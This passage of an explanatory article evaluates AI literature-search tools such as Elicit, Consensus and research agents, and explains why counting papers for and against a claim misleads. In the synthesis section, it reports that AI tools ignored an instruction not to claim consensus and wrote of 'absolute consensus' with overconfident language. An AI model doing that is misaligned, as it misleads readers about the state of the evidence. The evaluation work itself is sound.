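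Human readers make mistakes too, so when a person checking an AI tool's labels disagrees with one, the tool isn't always wrong. *Evaluating the AI tool Elicit as a semi-automated second reviewer*, a 2025 test on 602 data points from 43 studies of psychology and skin disease, compared both Elicit's and human reviewers' answers with the researchers' consensus answers. Elicit scored 81.4% and the humans 86.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Lagisz and colleagues found eight errors in their human-extracted data with Elicit's help.

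General language models also tend to leave things out. Li, Mathrani and Susnjak (2026), in *What level of automation is “good enough”?*, had Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3 and GPT-4o mini extract statistical results, risk-of-bias judgements and study characteristics from medical trials. Precision was high but recall was poor, because the models omitted key information. Instructions written for the specific task raised recall by up to 15%. All three models are much less capable than those now available.

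### A test against 718 expert-checked claims

Extraction tests check facts about one paper at a time. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (Ai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests the next step, in which a system reads several papers and gives a verdict on a claim. Its dataset, ProClaim-eval, contains 718 claims from five expert-maintained databases. One claim is that a certain object is a planet orbiting a certain star, and another is that one protein directly activates a second.

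The researchers took each correct answer from the database's records. For example, a planet that astronomers confirmed in 2024 or later counted as "support" if at least two publications backed it, and a published planet that astronomers later ruled out counted as "refute". Systems could also answer "uncertain", which counted as not matching the correct answer.

A first test used the 406 claims from two databases of molecular biology. For each claim, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a language model from Anthropic, read one abstract that experts had chosen as the reference. Its verdict matched the database for 60.3% of the claims. When it instead read five abstracts from an ordinary search, its verdict matched for 52.2%. Since 222 of the 406 claims are true according to the databases, a program that answered "support" every time would have scored 54.7%.

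In both conditions, the model labeled too many claims as refuted. When an abstract did not clearly support a claim, the model tended to treat the lack of support as evidence against it. The test's rules partly encouraged this because they defined "refute" to include cases where a thorough search finds no supporting evidence, but five abstracts are not a thorough search. An agreement score has the same problem if a tool counts papers that don't address the claim as "no".

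Ai and colleagues then ran several systems on all 718 claims. The table shows four of them, all using Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each cell gives the system's agreement with the database, followed in brackets by the share of claims on which it answered "uncertain". In "repeated search", a simple agent searched, read the results and decided what to search for next. ProClaim, the researchers' own system, also searches repeatedly but stores each relevant fact in a separate file with its source and a stance label.

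| Subject and database | Claims | No search | Five abstracts | Repeated search | ProClaim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein interactions (SIGNOR) | 101 | 63% (26%) | 66% (10%) | 78% (10%) | 80% (12%) |
| Signals between cells (ConnectomeDB) | 305 | 53% (25%) | 48% (12%) | 70% (8%) | 78% (5%) |
| Gene regulation (ExTRI) | 125 | 21% (66%) | 60% (6%) | 74% (16%) | 72% (14%) |
| Planets around other stars (NASA Exoplanet Archive) | 102 | 7% (89%) | 36% (55%) | 55% (39%) | 66% (14%) |
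| States of atomic nuclei (NUBASE) | 85 | 5% (95%) | 13% (32%) | 18% (71%) | 52% (36%) |

Searching repeatedly increased agreement substantially. Weighted by the number of claims, agreement rose from about 47% with five abstracts to about 64% with the simple agent and 73% with ProClaim. The coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which the researchers gave the same search tools, each reached 68%. They beat ProClaim on protein interactions and gene regulation but did badly on atomic nuclei, where they abstained on more than half of the claims.

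On the nuclear claims, reading a few abstracts also led the model to replace sensible abstentions with wrong answers. Without a search, it answered "uncertain" on 95% of them. With five abstracts, it abstained on only 32% and agreed with the database on 13%, so on the other 55% it was wrong or, perhaps in a few cases, gave no usable answer. Because 77 of the 85 nuclear claims are true, most of the errors must have been true claims that the model refuted.

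How the system stored what it had read also mattered. On a sample of 200 claims, Ai and colleagues gave the same model the same papers in different forms. The model agreed with the databases on 65% of the claims when it read abstracts, 70% when it read full texts where available, and 77% when it read a list of relevant facts, each with a stance label and a source. This suggests that it may be useful to have an AI assistant extract the relevant findings from each paper before it gives a verdict.

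The better results required processing far more text. ProClaim's main model processed roughly 600,000 to 1.2 million tokens (words or parts of words) of input per claim, compared with about 1,000 to 2,400 for five abstracts. A product that answers in a few seconds is unlikely to process that much.

The study did not test Consensus or Elicit, so these percentages don't measure their accuracy. The claims are also unusually hard. For most of the dataset, the researchers removed claims that a small language model could reliably answer without searching, which partly explains the very low scores in the "no search" column.

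Every correct answer is either "support" or "refute", which is the more serious limitation for judging how settled a claim is. The dataset leaves out nuclear states whose existence is uncertain, for example, so it can't show whether a system recognises an unresolved dispute. A system that answered "uncertain" because the papers conflicted would lose a point. The databases also set different standards for support, with ConnectomeDB claims needing at least two publications and gene regulation claims at least five papers. Two papers and a curator's approval are good grounds for adding a claim to a database, but not enough to settle whether it is true.

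The claims also follow fixed templates, such as "{object} is a planet orbiting the star {star}". These name exact things and relationships, so their wording is mostly unambiguous. With a question like "Does chess improve academic performance?", the reader has to decide which children, which subjects and how large an improvement to consider, so agreement might be lower on such questions even with better searching.

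The main results come from one model with its extended reasoning mode switched off, although Gemini 2.5 Flash was also tested in the two simplest conditions. A related paper, *EMBL AI Librarian* (2026), used an earlier set of 419 claims from the two molecular biology databases. Replacing ProClaim's search with one built on Europe PMC, a free index of life-science papers, raised agreement from 75% to 80%. That study also used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for the verdicts, and some of its researchers are from the same institute as Ai's team. Newer models may well do better on these claims, particularly with their reasoning modes on, but neither study tested them.

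### Mentions counted as discussion

A later stage of the Spanish plume study provides some evidence on newer models. After testing how well AI tools could find the 102 articles, Al Kalbani and colleagues gave PDFs of them all to Codex (running GPT-5.6 Sol), Claude Code (running Claude Opus 5) and Google's NotebookLM. The tools had to fill in a table about each article, including whether it discussed the Spanish plume in substance or only mentioned it in passing.

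All three tools correctly identified the 18 articles with a substantial discussion. But Codex also put 79% of the 84 passing mentions in that group, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%. Codex's table therefore listed 84 articles as substantial, compared with 18 in the benchmark. Codex's agreement with the benchmark, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.09 and Claude Code's was 0.34, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

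This error resembles mistaking background for a finding. The tools weren't assigning stance labels, but a paper that mentions a claim in one sentence can enter an agreement score in the same way. Scite made the opposite error in the librarians' test, labelling most of the support and criticism as mere mentions.

The tools made mistakes even when they quoted the article accurately. Every quotation from Codex and Claude Code matched the article word for word, while NotebookLM altered the wording of 7 of its 101 quotations.

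In another column, the tools applied the same instruction very differently. According to the benchmark, seven articles describe a prefrontal trough, a line of low pressure ahead of a cold front. Codex found one of the seven and made no false claims. Claude Code found four and added 10 wrong ones, and NotebookLM found six and added 33. Counting the entries would therefore have given 1, 14 or 39 articles, depending on the tool.

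The researchers next asked the same tools to write a synthesis of the 102 articles. Two experts in severe storms rated the texts without knowing which tool had written each one, and found them largely accurate. The weak part was the discussion of where the literature agrees. The researchers had instructed the tools not to describe anything as a consensus unless the articles demonstrated it, but NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus". One expert said that all three tools used unusually strong and confident language in that part.

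One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer, as several of the articles do. The 1968 paper that first described the phenomenon has warm, dry air above a moist layer. The tool had read its sources correctly and repeated their mistake, so comparing its labels with the papers would not reveal the error.

As in the search test, each tool ran only once. The two experts gave the same rating only 24% of the time, and one of them had led the review used as the benchmark. But both noticed the overconfidence about agreement in the research, and statements about agreement are the kind people want from these tools.

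### Questions with more than two answers

For some questions, even a perfect reader couldn't sort the papers into yes and no. High-temperature superconductors, for example, carry electricity without resistance at temperatures that the standard theory can't explain. Physicists have argued for decades about why, and they have several rival explanations.

Cheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?*, tried to map this debate with a language model. They defined nine possible mechanisms of superconductivity and had GPT-5 mini score how strongly each of nearly 18,000 highly cited papers supported each one, from 0 to 5. The model found 9,740 instances of support across 5,446 papers, an average of 1.79 for each of those papers.

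Someone could instead ask nine yes/no questions, one for each mechanism. If any score above zero counted as a yes, the nine yes shares among those 5,446 papers would add up to 179%. Two rival mechanisms could each appear to have majority support, because a paper that gives both a role would count for both. A paper that argues for one mechanism without mentioning another has no clear answer for the second, although a tool might record a "no".

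The answer also depends on the material. Papers on cuprates, a family of copper-based superconductors, dominate the collection, so a total across all materials mostly reflects what researchers think about cuprates. Cheng and colleagues therefore analysed each family separately. A user can do something similar by asking about one material at a time and comparing the rival explanations in one table.

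Cheng and colleagues tested their method on 50 papers. The scores stayed fairly stable when they reworded the instructions or changed the model's settings, and varied most when they switched to a different model. Stable scores can still be wrong, but the broad patterns did match what specialists know about the field. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't fully separate what a paper found from how its authors interpreted it. That is a large gap in this field, because the same measurement can often fit several mechanisms.

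### Auditing the labels by hand

When a meter has 20 papers or fewer, a reader can check all of them. This is usually more informative than any published accuracy figure because it tests the tool on the question the reader is asking.

1. Save the exact question, the date, the list of papers and the label for each one. If the tool shows a supporting passage, save that too.
2. Write down what counts as a yes before reading anything. The rule should name the population, the outcome and any comparison. It should also provide for papers that don't answer the question and for results too imprecise to point either way.
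3. Hide the tool's labels, preferably by having someone else prepare the list. A reader who has seen "yes" will tend to find reasons for it.
4. Read the results section and the main tables of each paper as well as the abstract. Record the paper's own result with its effect size and confidence interval, and copy out the sentence or table entry that decides the label.
5. Have a second person label some of the papers independently. The volunteers who rated climate abstracts for Cook and colleagues disagreed on a third of the endorsement ratings at first, so a single reader's labels are not a perfect standard.
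6. Compare the two sets of labels, and note the direction of each error as well as the number of errors.

With a longer list, the reader can check all the opposing and mixed papers and a random sample of the supporting ones. Suppose a tool shows 50 papers, 40 on yes and 10 on no. The reader checks all 10 no papers and finds that 4 actually support the claim. She then checks 15 of the yes papers, chosen at random, and finds that 14 are right and one is really a no. If the same proportion holds for all 40, about 37.3 of them are truly yes. The estimate is:

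(40 × 14/15 + 4) ÷ 50 = 83%

This calculation is easier than the earlier correction because the reader has measured how often each displayed label is right and doesn't have to assume error rates. The result is close to the displayed 80% because the errors in the two groups nearly cancel out. But the tool mislabeled 4 of the 10 papers it listed as opposing the claim, so that list is a poor guide to which papers oppose it.

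The 83% is also uncertain. One error in a sample of 15 is compatible with 1 to about 10 errors among the 40 yes papers, so true support could be between about 68% and 86%. Reading the other 25 yes papers would remove that uncertainty.

If a paper turns out not to answer the question, like the invented paper on career satisfaction in the Elicit example, the reader should remove it from the total instead of counting it as "no".

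If most of the tool's mistakes come from papers for which it had only the abstract, the reader can focus on getting the full texts of the other papers in that group. If they come from papers that studied a different population or outcome from the one in the claim, a narrower question may prevent them. When the tool and both readers each give a paper a different label, its results usually don't fit the categories, and it is better to describe that paper individually than to include it in the count.

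## Why counting papers for and against a claim misleads

Even if a tool finds every relevant paper and labels each one exactly as its authors would, its score can still favour the wrong conclusion, because counting papers for and against a claim ignores the studies' size, effect and quality. Researchers call this method *vote counting*. Tay describes the Consensus Meter as essentially a form of vote counting, and writes that systematic reviewers largely abandoned the approach decades ago.

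The biggest problem is low *statistical power*. A study's power is its chance of reaching statistical significance if the effect it tests for is real. Small studies of modest effects have low power, so most of them miss the effect, and each one that does is then counted as a paper that doesn't support the claim.

### Twenty small trials of a real effect

Suppose chess lessons raise mathematics marks by 0.4 standard deviations, which is 6 points on a test with a standard deviation of 15. Twenty trials each compare 25 pupils who had lessons with 25 who did not.

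Because the groups are small, chance differences between pupils scatter the trials' estimates around 0.4. The standard error, the usual measure of this scatter, is √(1/25 + 1/25) = 0.28, so estimates of 0.1 and 0.7 would both be unremarkable. To be significant at the 5% level, an estimate from a trial of this size must be at least 0.57, and only about 29% of trials will produce one. A trial that estimated the effect correctly, at 0.4, would have a p-value of 0.16, and its authors would report no significant effect. With 100 pupils per group, the same estimate would have a p-value of 0.005.

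So about 6 of the 20 trials would end up under "yes". The actual number depends on chance, and the binomial distribution gives the probability of each possible number *x*:

P(*x*) = C(20, *x*) × 0.29ˣ × 0.71²⁰⁻ˣ

Here C(20, *x*) is the number of ways of choosing *x* trials out of 20. The probabilities for 11 to 20 trials add up to 1.3%, so a majority count would miss this real effect about 99% of the time.

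A meta-analysis of the same trials would almost certainly detect the effect. Because the trials are all the same size, the pooled estimate is the average of the 20 estimates, which should be close to 0.4. Its standard error is 0.28 ÷ √20 = 0.063, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.28 to 0.52.

### More studies make the count worse

In 1980, the statisticians Hedges and Olkin showed in *Psychological Bulletin* that when each study has low power, adding studies makes a majority count more likely to miss a real effect. The table shows this for trials like the ones above.

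| Number of trials | Chance that a majority are significant | Chance that the pooled estimate is significant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 29% |
| 5 | 15% | 89% |
| 10 | 4% | 99% |
| 20 | 1.3% | Over 99.9% |
| 50 | 0.05% | Over 99.9% |

Luck can produce a majority of significant results when there are only a few trials, but with many trials the share of significant results settles close to 29%. For 20 trials, the average number of significant results is 5.8 and the standard deviation is 2.0, so a majority of 11 is 2.6 standard deviations above the average. For 80 trials, the average is 23.2 and the standard deviation is 4.1, so a majority of 41 is 4.4 standard deviations above the average.

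Adding studies makes the count more reliable if their power is above 50%, and less reliable if it is below. To reach 50% power for an effect of 0.4, a trial needs about 50 pupils per group, twice as many as these trials had. Letting the largest category win doesn't solve the problem. Viechtbauer (2016) notes that this rule also fails to find a true effect as low-powered studies accumulate, because "not significant" remains the largest category.

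Pooling works better because it uses each trial's estimate, not only whether it passed a threshold. *Power analysis for random‐effects meta‐analysis* proves that if all the studies share one true effect, the pooled estimate has more power than any single study. But the effect may differ between schools. If it varied with a standard deviation of 0.2, the interval for the average effect in the 20 trials would widen to about 0.25 to 0.55, which still excludes zero.

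A power of 29% isn't unusually low. Stanley, Carter and Doucouliagos (2017), in *What Meta-Analyses Reveal about the Replicability of Psychological Research*, surveyed 200 meta-analyses covering nearly 8,000 papers. They took the median power in each area of research, and the median of those figures was about 36%. Only about 8% of studies reached the conventional target of 80%. If 20 studies each had a power of 36%, there would be about a 6% chance that a majority were significant.

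The 6 significant trials out of 20 are strong evidence that chess helps, if nothing else is wrong. If chess had no effect, only 2.5% of trials would show a significant benefit by chance, and the probability of getting six or more out of 20 would be about 7 in a million. The right comparison for 30% is therefore 2.5%, not the 50% needed for a majority.

That comparison works only if researchers publish every trial and analyse each one as planned. Otherwise, the count can be wrong in the opposite direction.

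### A hundred studies of an effect that doesn't exist

Suppose 100 studies test a treatment that does nothing. The researchers try several outcomes, subgroups and follow-up times, and report whichever analysis gives the most favorable result. As a result, 30 of the studies report a statistically significant benefit. Journals publish all 30, but only 7 of the other 70. A tool that finds every published paper will find 37, of which 30 (81%) support the claim that the treatment works.

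These figures are invented, but the 30 is plausible. Testing many outcomes makes a chance finding likely, as in the earlier example of a trial with ten outcomes. Just five outcomes, two subgroups and two follow-up times give 20 combinations.

The same publication habits similarly affect studies of a real benefit. The table compares trials of the useless treatment with 100 small trials of the chess lessons that were all analysed as planned.

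| | Real effect, planned analysis | No effect, flexible analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Studies carried out | 100 | 100 |
| Significant benefit, all published | 29 | 30 |
| Other results | 71 | 70 |
| Other results published | 7 | 7 |
| Published papers that support the claim | 81% | 81% |

A true claim and a false claim can get the same score when papers for and against them are counted. To tell the claims apart, a reader would need to know how many studies went unpublished and how the researchers chose their analyses, and the count includes neither.

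If journals published half of the results that showed no significant benefit from the useless treatment, support would fall from 81% to 46%. If the researchers had each kept to one planned analysis, only two or three of the 100 studies would have shown a significant benefit, and support would be about 20% even with the original publication rate. Tay notes that Consensus reduces publication bias by including preprints, but preprints don't help with studies that nobody wrote up. For medical treatments, a reader can check a trial registry for studies that finished years ago and have no published results.

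Counting papers can mislead when one favourable result decides how a whole paper counts, as in a dispute about *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is going on around them. In a 2019 review, Endsley examined whether measures of situation awareness predict how well people perform a task, such as flying a plane. The review gave a paper full marks if at least one of its results was significant, so a paper with one significant result out of ten scored the same as one where all ten were significant.

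Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues (2020), in *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification*, worked out how lenient this rule is. With the typical sample of 24 people and a correlation of 0.29, a single test had a 41% chance of being significant. The typical paper reported three results. If they are independent, the chance that at least one is significant is:

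1 − (1 − 0.41)³ = 79%

Bakdash and colleagues then went back to 38 of the papers, which reported 241 results. When they included every result, they found an overall correlation of 0.29. Endsley's averages, which used only significant and nearly significant results, gave 0.46, which is 56% higher. Of the 241 results, 222 were below 0.46.

Even 0.29 may be too high, because Bakdash and colleagues counted 139 further results in 14 of the papers that the researchers had evidently tested but had left out or described only as non-significant. Bakdash and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis wasn't a systematic review, so it is better evidence about the scoring rule than about situation awareness. A tool that labels a paper by its most prominent result could produce the same inflation, even if it interprets the abstract correctly.

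A meta-analysis of the 37 published papers on the useless treatment would also be wrong, because it too would leave out the unpublished results. But it would record each study's size and effect, so an analyst could check whether the smaller studies report larger effects, which is a common sign of unpublished null results. A list of labels doesn't include the data needed for this check.

### Effects of very different sizes

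A large effect and a negligible one can produce the same count. Suppose the true benefit of chess is only 0.04 standard deviations, or 0.6 points on the test, and each of the 20 trials has 2,500 pupils per group. The effect is ten times smaller than before, but the estimates are ten times more precise. Each trial therefore still has 29% power, and the count would again be about 6 trials for the claim and 14 not for it. A headteacher might pay for a gain of 6 points but probably not for a gain of 0.6.

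The supporting papers are also a poor guide to the size of an effect. In the original example, a trial needed an estimate of at least 0.57 to be significant, so every "yes" paper overstates the true effect of 0.4. On average, the "yes" papers would report a little over 0.7. Arel-Bundock, Briggs and colleagues, writing about political science, warn that when power is low, a significant estimate is likely to be many times the true effect. Someone who reads only the supporting papers will therefore tend to overestimate the effect.

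Small studies can also outnumber a much better one. The textbook chapter *Why vote-counting is bad* gives a hypothetical example of two very small studies that find large effects and a later, more serious one that finds almost none. The count is two to one in favour, but the two supporting studies have only 50 participants between them and the third has 550. If the small studies each found an effect of 0.9 and the large one found 0.02, an average weighted by number of participants would be about 0.09.

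### Answers to different questions

When a question is broad, the score also depends on which version of it researchers have studied most. Suppose 20 papers test whether homework improves school results, and a benefit is reported by 12 of the 14 on secondary pupils and 1 of the 6 on primary pupils. The tally is 13 out of 20, or 65%, but support is 86% for secondary pupils and 17% for primary pupils, so the combined figure describes neither group.

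If researchers then published 14 more studies of primary pupils with the same mix of results, the score would fall to about 45%, even though the pattern of results within each age group had not changed.

Counting papers doesn't solve the problem of studies being too different to pool, although people sometimes defend it on those grounds. McKenzie and Brennan (2024) write that arguments against combining very diverse studies in a meta-analysis apply equally to the alternatives, including vote counting. Their chapter, *Synthesizing and presenting findings using other methods*, is part of the *Cochrane Handbook*, a standard guide to systematic reviews in health care. For example, if it makes no sense to average the effects of homework on six-year-olds and sixteen-year-olds, adding up the papers doesn't make much sense either.

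### Counting the same evidence twice

A tally treats every paper as a separate piece of evidence, but several papers can report on the same people. Suppose a search finds ten papers on whether a vegetable-rich diet prevents depression:

- Five analyse the same national health survey, and all five find a benefit.
- One is a review that relies mainly on those five papers, and it also finds a benefit.
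- Four are independent studies, of which one finds a benefit and three do not.

The tool shows 70% support because seven of the ten papers support the claim. But the papers use only five separate sets of data, and two of those, or 40%, support it. If the survey measured diet badly, the same flaw affects six of the seven supporting papers.

Counting five results twice also makes the evidence look more certain than it is, because ten independent results would leave less room for chance. The same problem affects more sophisticated methods. In a 2025 simulation, *Six ways to handle dependent effect sizes in meta-analytic structural equation modeling*, treating related results as independent was one of the two approaches with the highest false positive rates.

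A reader can often spot shared data when two papers give the same survey name, trial registration number or distinctive sample size. The simplest remedy is to group the papers by dataset and count each group once. A good review may be more useful than the whole tally, but a count of individual studies should leave reviews out because their evidence is often already on the list.

A single study that reports several outcomes can also distort a count. McKenzie and Brennan advise counting one outcome per study. In their worked example, 15 trials of care during pregnancy and birth reported 32 measures of satisfaction, with up to 11 in a single trial. The hypothetical reviewers had decided in advance which kind of measure to prefer.

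### Counting by direction

In the *Cochrane Handbook*, McKenzie and Brennan call vote counting by statistical significance "unacceptable", for the reasons Hedges and Olkin identified. They allow counting by the direction of the effect when studies report too little for a meta-analysis. For each study, the reviewer asks only whether the estimate favours the treatment or the comparison group, ignoring its size and significance.

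This gives a very different result for the 20 chess trials. With a true effect of 0.4 and a standard error of 0.28, about 92% of trials will have an estimate above zero, even though only 29% are significant. Typically, 18 trials would count in favour of chess and 2 against.

A *sign test* shows whether a split like that could easily be due to chance. If chess had no effect, each trial would be equally likely to fall on either side, like the toss of a coin. Twenty tosses have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences. Of these, 1 has no tails, 20 have one and 190 have two, for a total of 211. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives:

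P = 2 × 211 ÷ 1,048,576 = 0.0004

A split of 18 to 2 would be very unlikely if chess made no difference. For these trials, the sign test would detect the effect more than 99% of the time, whereas checking whether most results are significant would detect it about 1% of the time.

McKenzie and Brennan's worked example shows the same contrast, using fabricated data loosely based on a real review that compares midwife-led care with other kinds. Twelve trials report a direction, and ten of them favour midwife-led care (P = 0.039). Only four of the twelve are significant at the 5% level, based on the P values listed in the example. A reader could therefore describe the same trials as "10 of 12 in favour" or "4 of 12 in favour", but the *Handbook* accepts only the first count.

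The sign test only checks whether there is any evidence of an effect. It doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and it gives a trial of 50 people the same weight as a trial of 5,000. Its percentage is also imprecise when there are few studies. For the 10 out of 12 studies, the 95% confidence interval runs from 55% to 95%.

Counting papers doesn't correct for publication bias either. Of the 37 published papers on the useless treatment, 30 show a significant benefit. If three of the other seven are in favour and four are against, the total is 33 in favour and 4 against. A sign test would then give a P value of about one in a million for an effect that doesn't exist.

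In an ordinary Consensus Meter reading, a paper whose estimate is positive but not significant could end up under "possibly", "mixed" or "no", depending on how its authors wrote it up and how the tool interpreted it. So the reading isn't a count by direction, and is closer to what McKenzie and Brennan call vote counting by subjective rules, in which reviewers combine direction, significance and size to sort studies into groups. They class this as unacceptable too, and add that others can't reproduce such a count unless the rules are described in detail. An Elicit column can do better if the user asks for the direction of the estimate "whether or not it is statistically significant".

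The same caution applies to sentences without numbers. McKenzie and Brennan warn that writers who use phrases such as "most studies found" are often vote counting without noticing. An AI assistant that writes "most studies show a benefit" may mean that most estimates were positive, that most were significant or that most abstracts sounded encouraging. In the 20 chess trials, the first would be true and the second false, so it's worth asking which one the assistant counted.

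### The meter as a first look

Tay lists most of these objections himself but still thinks the meter has a use. He compares it to what the digital literacy researcher Mike Caulfield calls "reading the room", getting a rough sense of where a field stands before studying it in detail. On this view, using the meter is closer to starting a scoping study (an early survey of what research exists) or a conversation about the literature than to doing a small meta-analysis.

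This defence holds in some fields. If 20 studies each have 80% power and researchers publish all of them, there is a 99.7% chance that most will find a significant result when the effect is real. When the treatment is useless, usually none or one will. A quick look at the percentage would then give the right impression, so the meter is more trustworthy in fields where studies are large and null results get published.

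Counting papers is also safer when they state positions rather than test for an effect. The volunteers in the climate study, for example, recorded each abstract's stated position on the cause of warming, so an abstract didn't count as a rejection merely because its study was too small to reach statistical significance.

But for small studies of modest effects, the first impression can be wrong in either direction. The 20 chess trials would show about 29% support for a true claim, and the 37 published papers on the useless treatment would show 81% support for a false one. A reader can't tell these situations apart from the percentage alone, and would need to check at least the sample sizes.

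Tay's best example of the meter being useful doesn't depend on the percentages either. In his chess search, the "yes" papers had weaker study designs. He also suggests checking whether the "no" papers are more recent. Both clues come from comparing the two groups of papers, and the meter would sort papers into those groups just as well without showing percentages.

The defence also depends on the reader taking a second look. Tay expects the meter to appeal most to undergraduates and less advanced users who want a quick scan, and they may be the least likely to look again. He thinks the meter can be a good teaching tool for them if someone explains its limits.

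For a list of 20 papers, the second look can be fairly short. The reader makes a table with columns for the dataset, the direction of the estimate, its size and the number of people studied. The reader can use the datasets to spot double counting, the directions to run a sign test, and the last two columns to check whether larger and smaller studies find effects of a similar size. If they do, the reader has learned much more than the original percentage could show. If the benefit shrinks as the studies get larger, as it does in the textbook case with 50 and 550 participants, even a score of 90% is a weak reason to believe the claim.

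## Weighing the studies by quality

Several of the tools display signs of a paper's quality, such as its study design or the standing of its journal. Some of these signs have little to do with whether a result is right, which limits their use in correcting a count that treats every paper equally.

### What the quality signals measure

Study design is the most useful signal. Random allocation makes the groups in a trial alike, on average, in everything except the treatment, while in an observational study researchers can only adjust for the differences they measured. In the 1980s and 1990s, large observational studies found less heart disease among women who took hormone replacement therapy. The Women's Health Initiative then randomly assigned more than 16,000 women to combined hormones or a placebo, and in 2002 it reported slightly more heart disease in the hormone group.

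But a design label doesn't show how well the researchers carried out the study. In *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments*, Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers appraise 50 randomised trials from published meta-analyses. The reviewers rated only 15 at low risk of bias and 11 at high risk, though all 50 would have the same "randomised trial" tag. Systematic reviews, which Consensus also places in its top tier, vary just as much in quality. The medical search engine Trip holds more than 550,000 of them, and Trip Database's *systematic review score explained* (2025) warns that many are badly done. Trip developed a score, based on signs of strong and weak methods, to show beside each review.

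The design label can also be wrong, and Tay gives no error rate for the language model that assigns it in Consensus. Bianchi and colleagues found that Elicit gave no wrong study design for 20 papers, but all 20 were randomised trials, so the test couldn't show whether Elicit would mistake another design for one. A tool could mistake a published trial plan for a completed trial, because the plan uses the same terms even though it has no results. It could also mistake a "Mendelian randomisation" study for a randomised trial, although such a study compares people by their genes and doesn't assign them to groups.

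A larger sample reduces the effect of chance on a result, but not the effect of bias. Surveying more people, for example, doesn't correct for a leading question. Language models extract the sample size from the paper, which may give several numbers, such as the pupils enrolled, the pupils tested and the schools they attended. Suppose a trial assigns 20 whole schools with 50 pupils each, and 15% of the variation in marks lies between schools. Its 1,000 pupils then provide about as much information as 120 pupils assigned individually, yet the trial would pass a filter for at least 500 participants.

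Citation counts measure attention. Tay notes that they depend heavily on the field and type of paper, and asks whether Consensus adjusts for this. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (2021), by Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy, compared citation counts with the results of three projects that had repeated published studies from psychology, economics and the journals *Nature* and *Science*. The papers that failed to replicate had more citations than those that replicated, and only 12% of the citations made after a failed replication acknowledged the failure. This undermines the use of citations as a mark of quality, though it doesn't show that obscure papers are more reliable than famous ones, because all the papers came from prominent journals.

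Consensus and Elicit both offer a filter based on the SCImago Journal Rank, which depends on how many citations a journal receives and the quality of those citations. Elicit calls its filter "Journal quality", although Elicit's *Filter by journal quality* explains that the ranking measures prestige. The filter's default setting, "All", keeps papers from unranked journals, but every other setting removes them, even Q4, the most lenient.

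Publication in a prestigious journal doesn't guarantee that a finding will replicate. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three leading psychology journals. Only 36% of the repeats produced a statistically significant result, compared with 97% of the originals. The project didn't repeat studies from minor journals for comparison, so it can't show whether a journal's prestige makes its findings more likely to replicate, less likely or neither.

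Consensus has another journal label, based on data from the company SciScore. It tags papers from "rigorous" journals, the top 50% on SciScore's index, and "very rigorous" ones, the top 10%. SciScore's software reads a paper's methods section. According to SciScore's *Research integrity for peer review*, it checks whether the authors report certain criteria and gives a score from 1 to 10. The criteria include blinding (keeping people unaware of who received which treatment), randomisation and a calculation of the sample size needed. A journal's index is its average score for a year.

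The tag on a paper describes what authors in that journal usually report, so a paper that scores 3 still gets the tag if the journal's average is high enough. Authors can also report randomisation that they carried out badly. The top half is a modest standard too, since SciScore's *Rigor and Transparency Index* found that authors routinely address fewer than half of the criteria.

When Consensus adopted the index, SciScore (2022) claimed only that it "may serve as a proxy for methodological quality". SciScore also reported that the index doesn't correlate with impact factor, a common citation-based measure of journals. The index is therefore a different signal from prestige, but the lack of correlation isn't evidence that results in high-scoring journals hold up more often. Tay also doubts that the criteria suit fields outside biomedicine. For example, economics papers have no cell lines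 to authenticate.

### Ranking, displaying and weighting

A tool can use quality signals to choose papers, display the signals beside the tally, or use them to weight the tally. Consensus ranks papers by its quality signals and displays those signals, but its tally still counts every paper equally. The table is based on Tay's descriptions from late 2025.

| Signal | Affects ranking | Offered as a filter | Shown to the reader |
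|---|---|---|---|
| Study design | Probably | Yes | Tags on papers; number of top-tier studies beside a meter answer |
| Sample size | Not listed | Yes | Table view and summaries of single papers |
| Citation count | Yes | Yes | "Highly cited" tags; average beside a meter answer |
| SCImago Journal Rank | Unclear | Yes | Average journal quartile beside a meter answer |
| SciScore label | Yes, as part of journal reputation | Not listed | Tags on papers |

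Study design is probably a ranking factor, but Tay includes it in one description of the ranking and omits it from another. Consensus still had its study-design filter in July 2026, according to Clarkson University. Its medical mode searches only about 8 million documents, made up of papers from the top 1,000 medical journals and about 50,000 clinical guidelines. This excludes good trials published in other journals.

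Elicit has no tally to weight, and those in scite and LeapSpace are plain counts, as their makers describe them.

Nobody knows how much weight the meter should give to studies of different quality. Suppose it counts six papers as yes and four as no, and the only randomised trials are two of the no papers. The unweighted score is 60% yes. Counting each trial double lowers it to 50%, and counting each triple lowers it to 43%. The choice of weight determines which side has the majority, and nothing in the studies justifies one choice over another. Systematic reviewers avoid this problem by judging bias separately and weighting the results by their precision.

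### Judging one trial's risk of bias

The usual tool for assessing randomised trials is RoB 2, the second version of Cochrane's risk-of-bias tool. A reviewer picks one result from the trial and rates each of five domains as low risk, some concerns or high risk. The table shows RoB 2 applied to the mathematics marks from an invented trial in which 75 pupils had chess lessons and 75 didn't.

| Domain | What the reviewer finds | Rating |
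|---|---|---|
| Randomisation | A computer assigned the pupils, and nobody could see the next assignment in advance | Low |
| Deviations from the intended lessons | Four pupils skipped chess, but the researchers analysed everyone in the assigned group | Low |
| Missing outcome data | 15 chess pupils left before the final test, mostly weaker ones, against 3 in the other group | High |
| Measurement of the outcome | Markers didn't know which pupils had learned chess | Low |
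| Selection of the reported result | The researchers published no plan, so the reviewer can't tell which outcome they meant to report | Some concerns |

The overall rating is high risk because one high-risk domain is enough. A result is at low risk overall only if every domain is at low risk. Several domains with some concerns can also make the overall rating high risk if the reviewer thinks that together they seriously weaken the result.

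The reviewer can also judge the probable direction of the bias. Losing weaker pupils from the chess group raises its average, so the trial probably overstates the benefit. A reader could not learn this from a journal label or citation count. SciScore might even give the paper a good score, because the paper reports both randomisation and blinding.

### How language models compare with human reviewers

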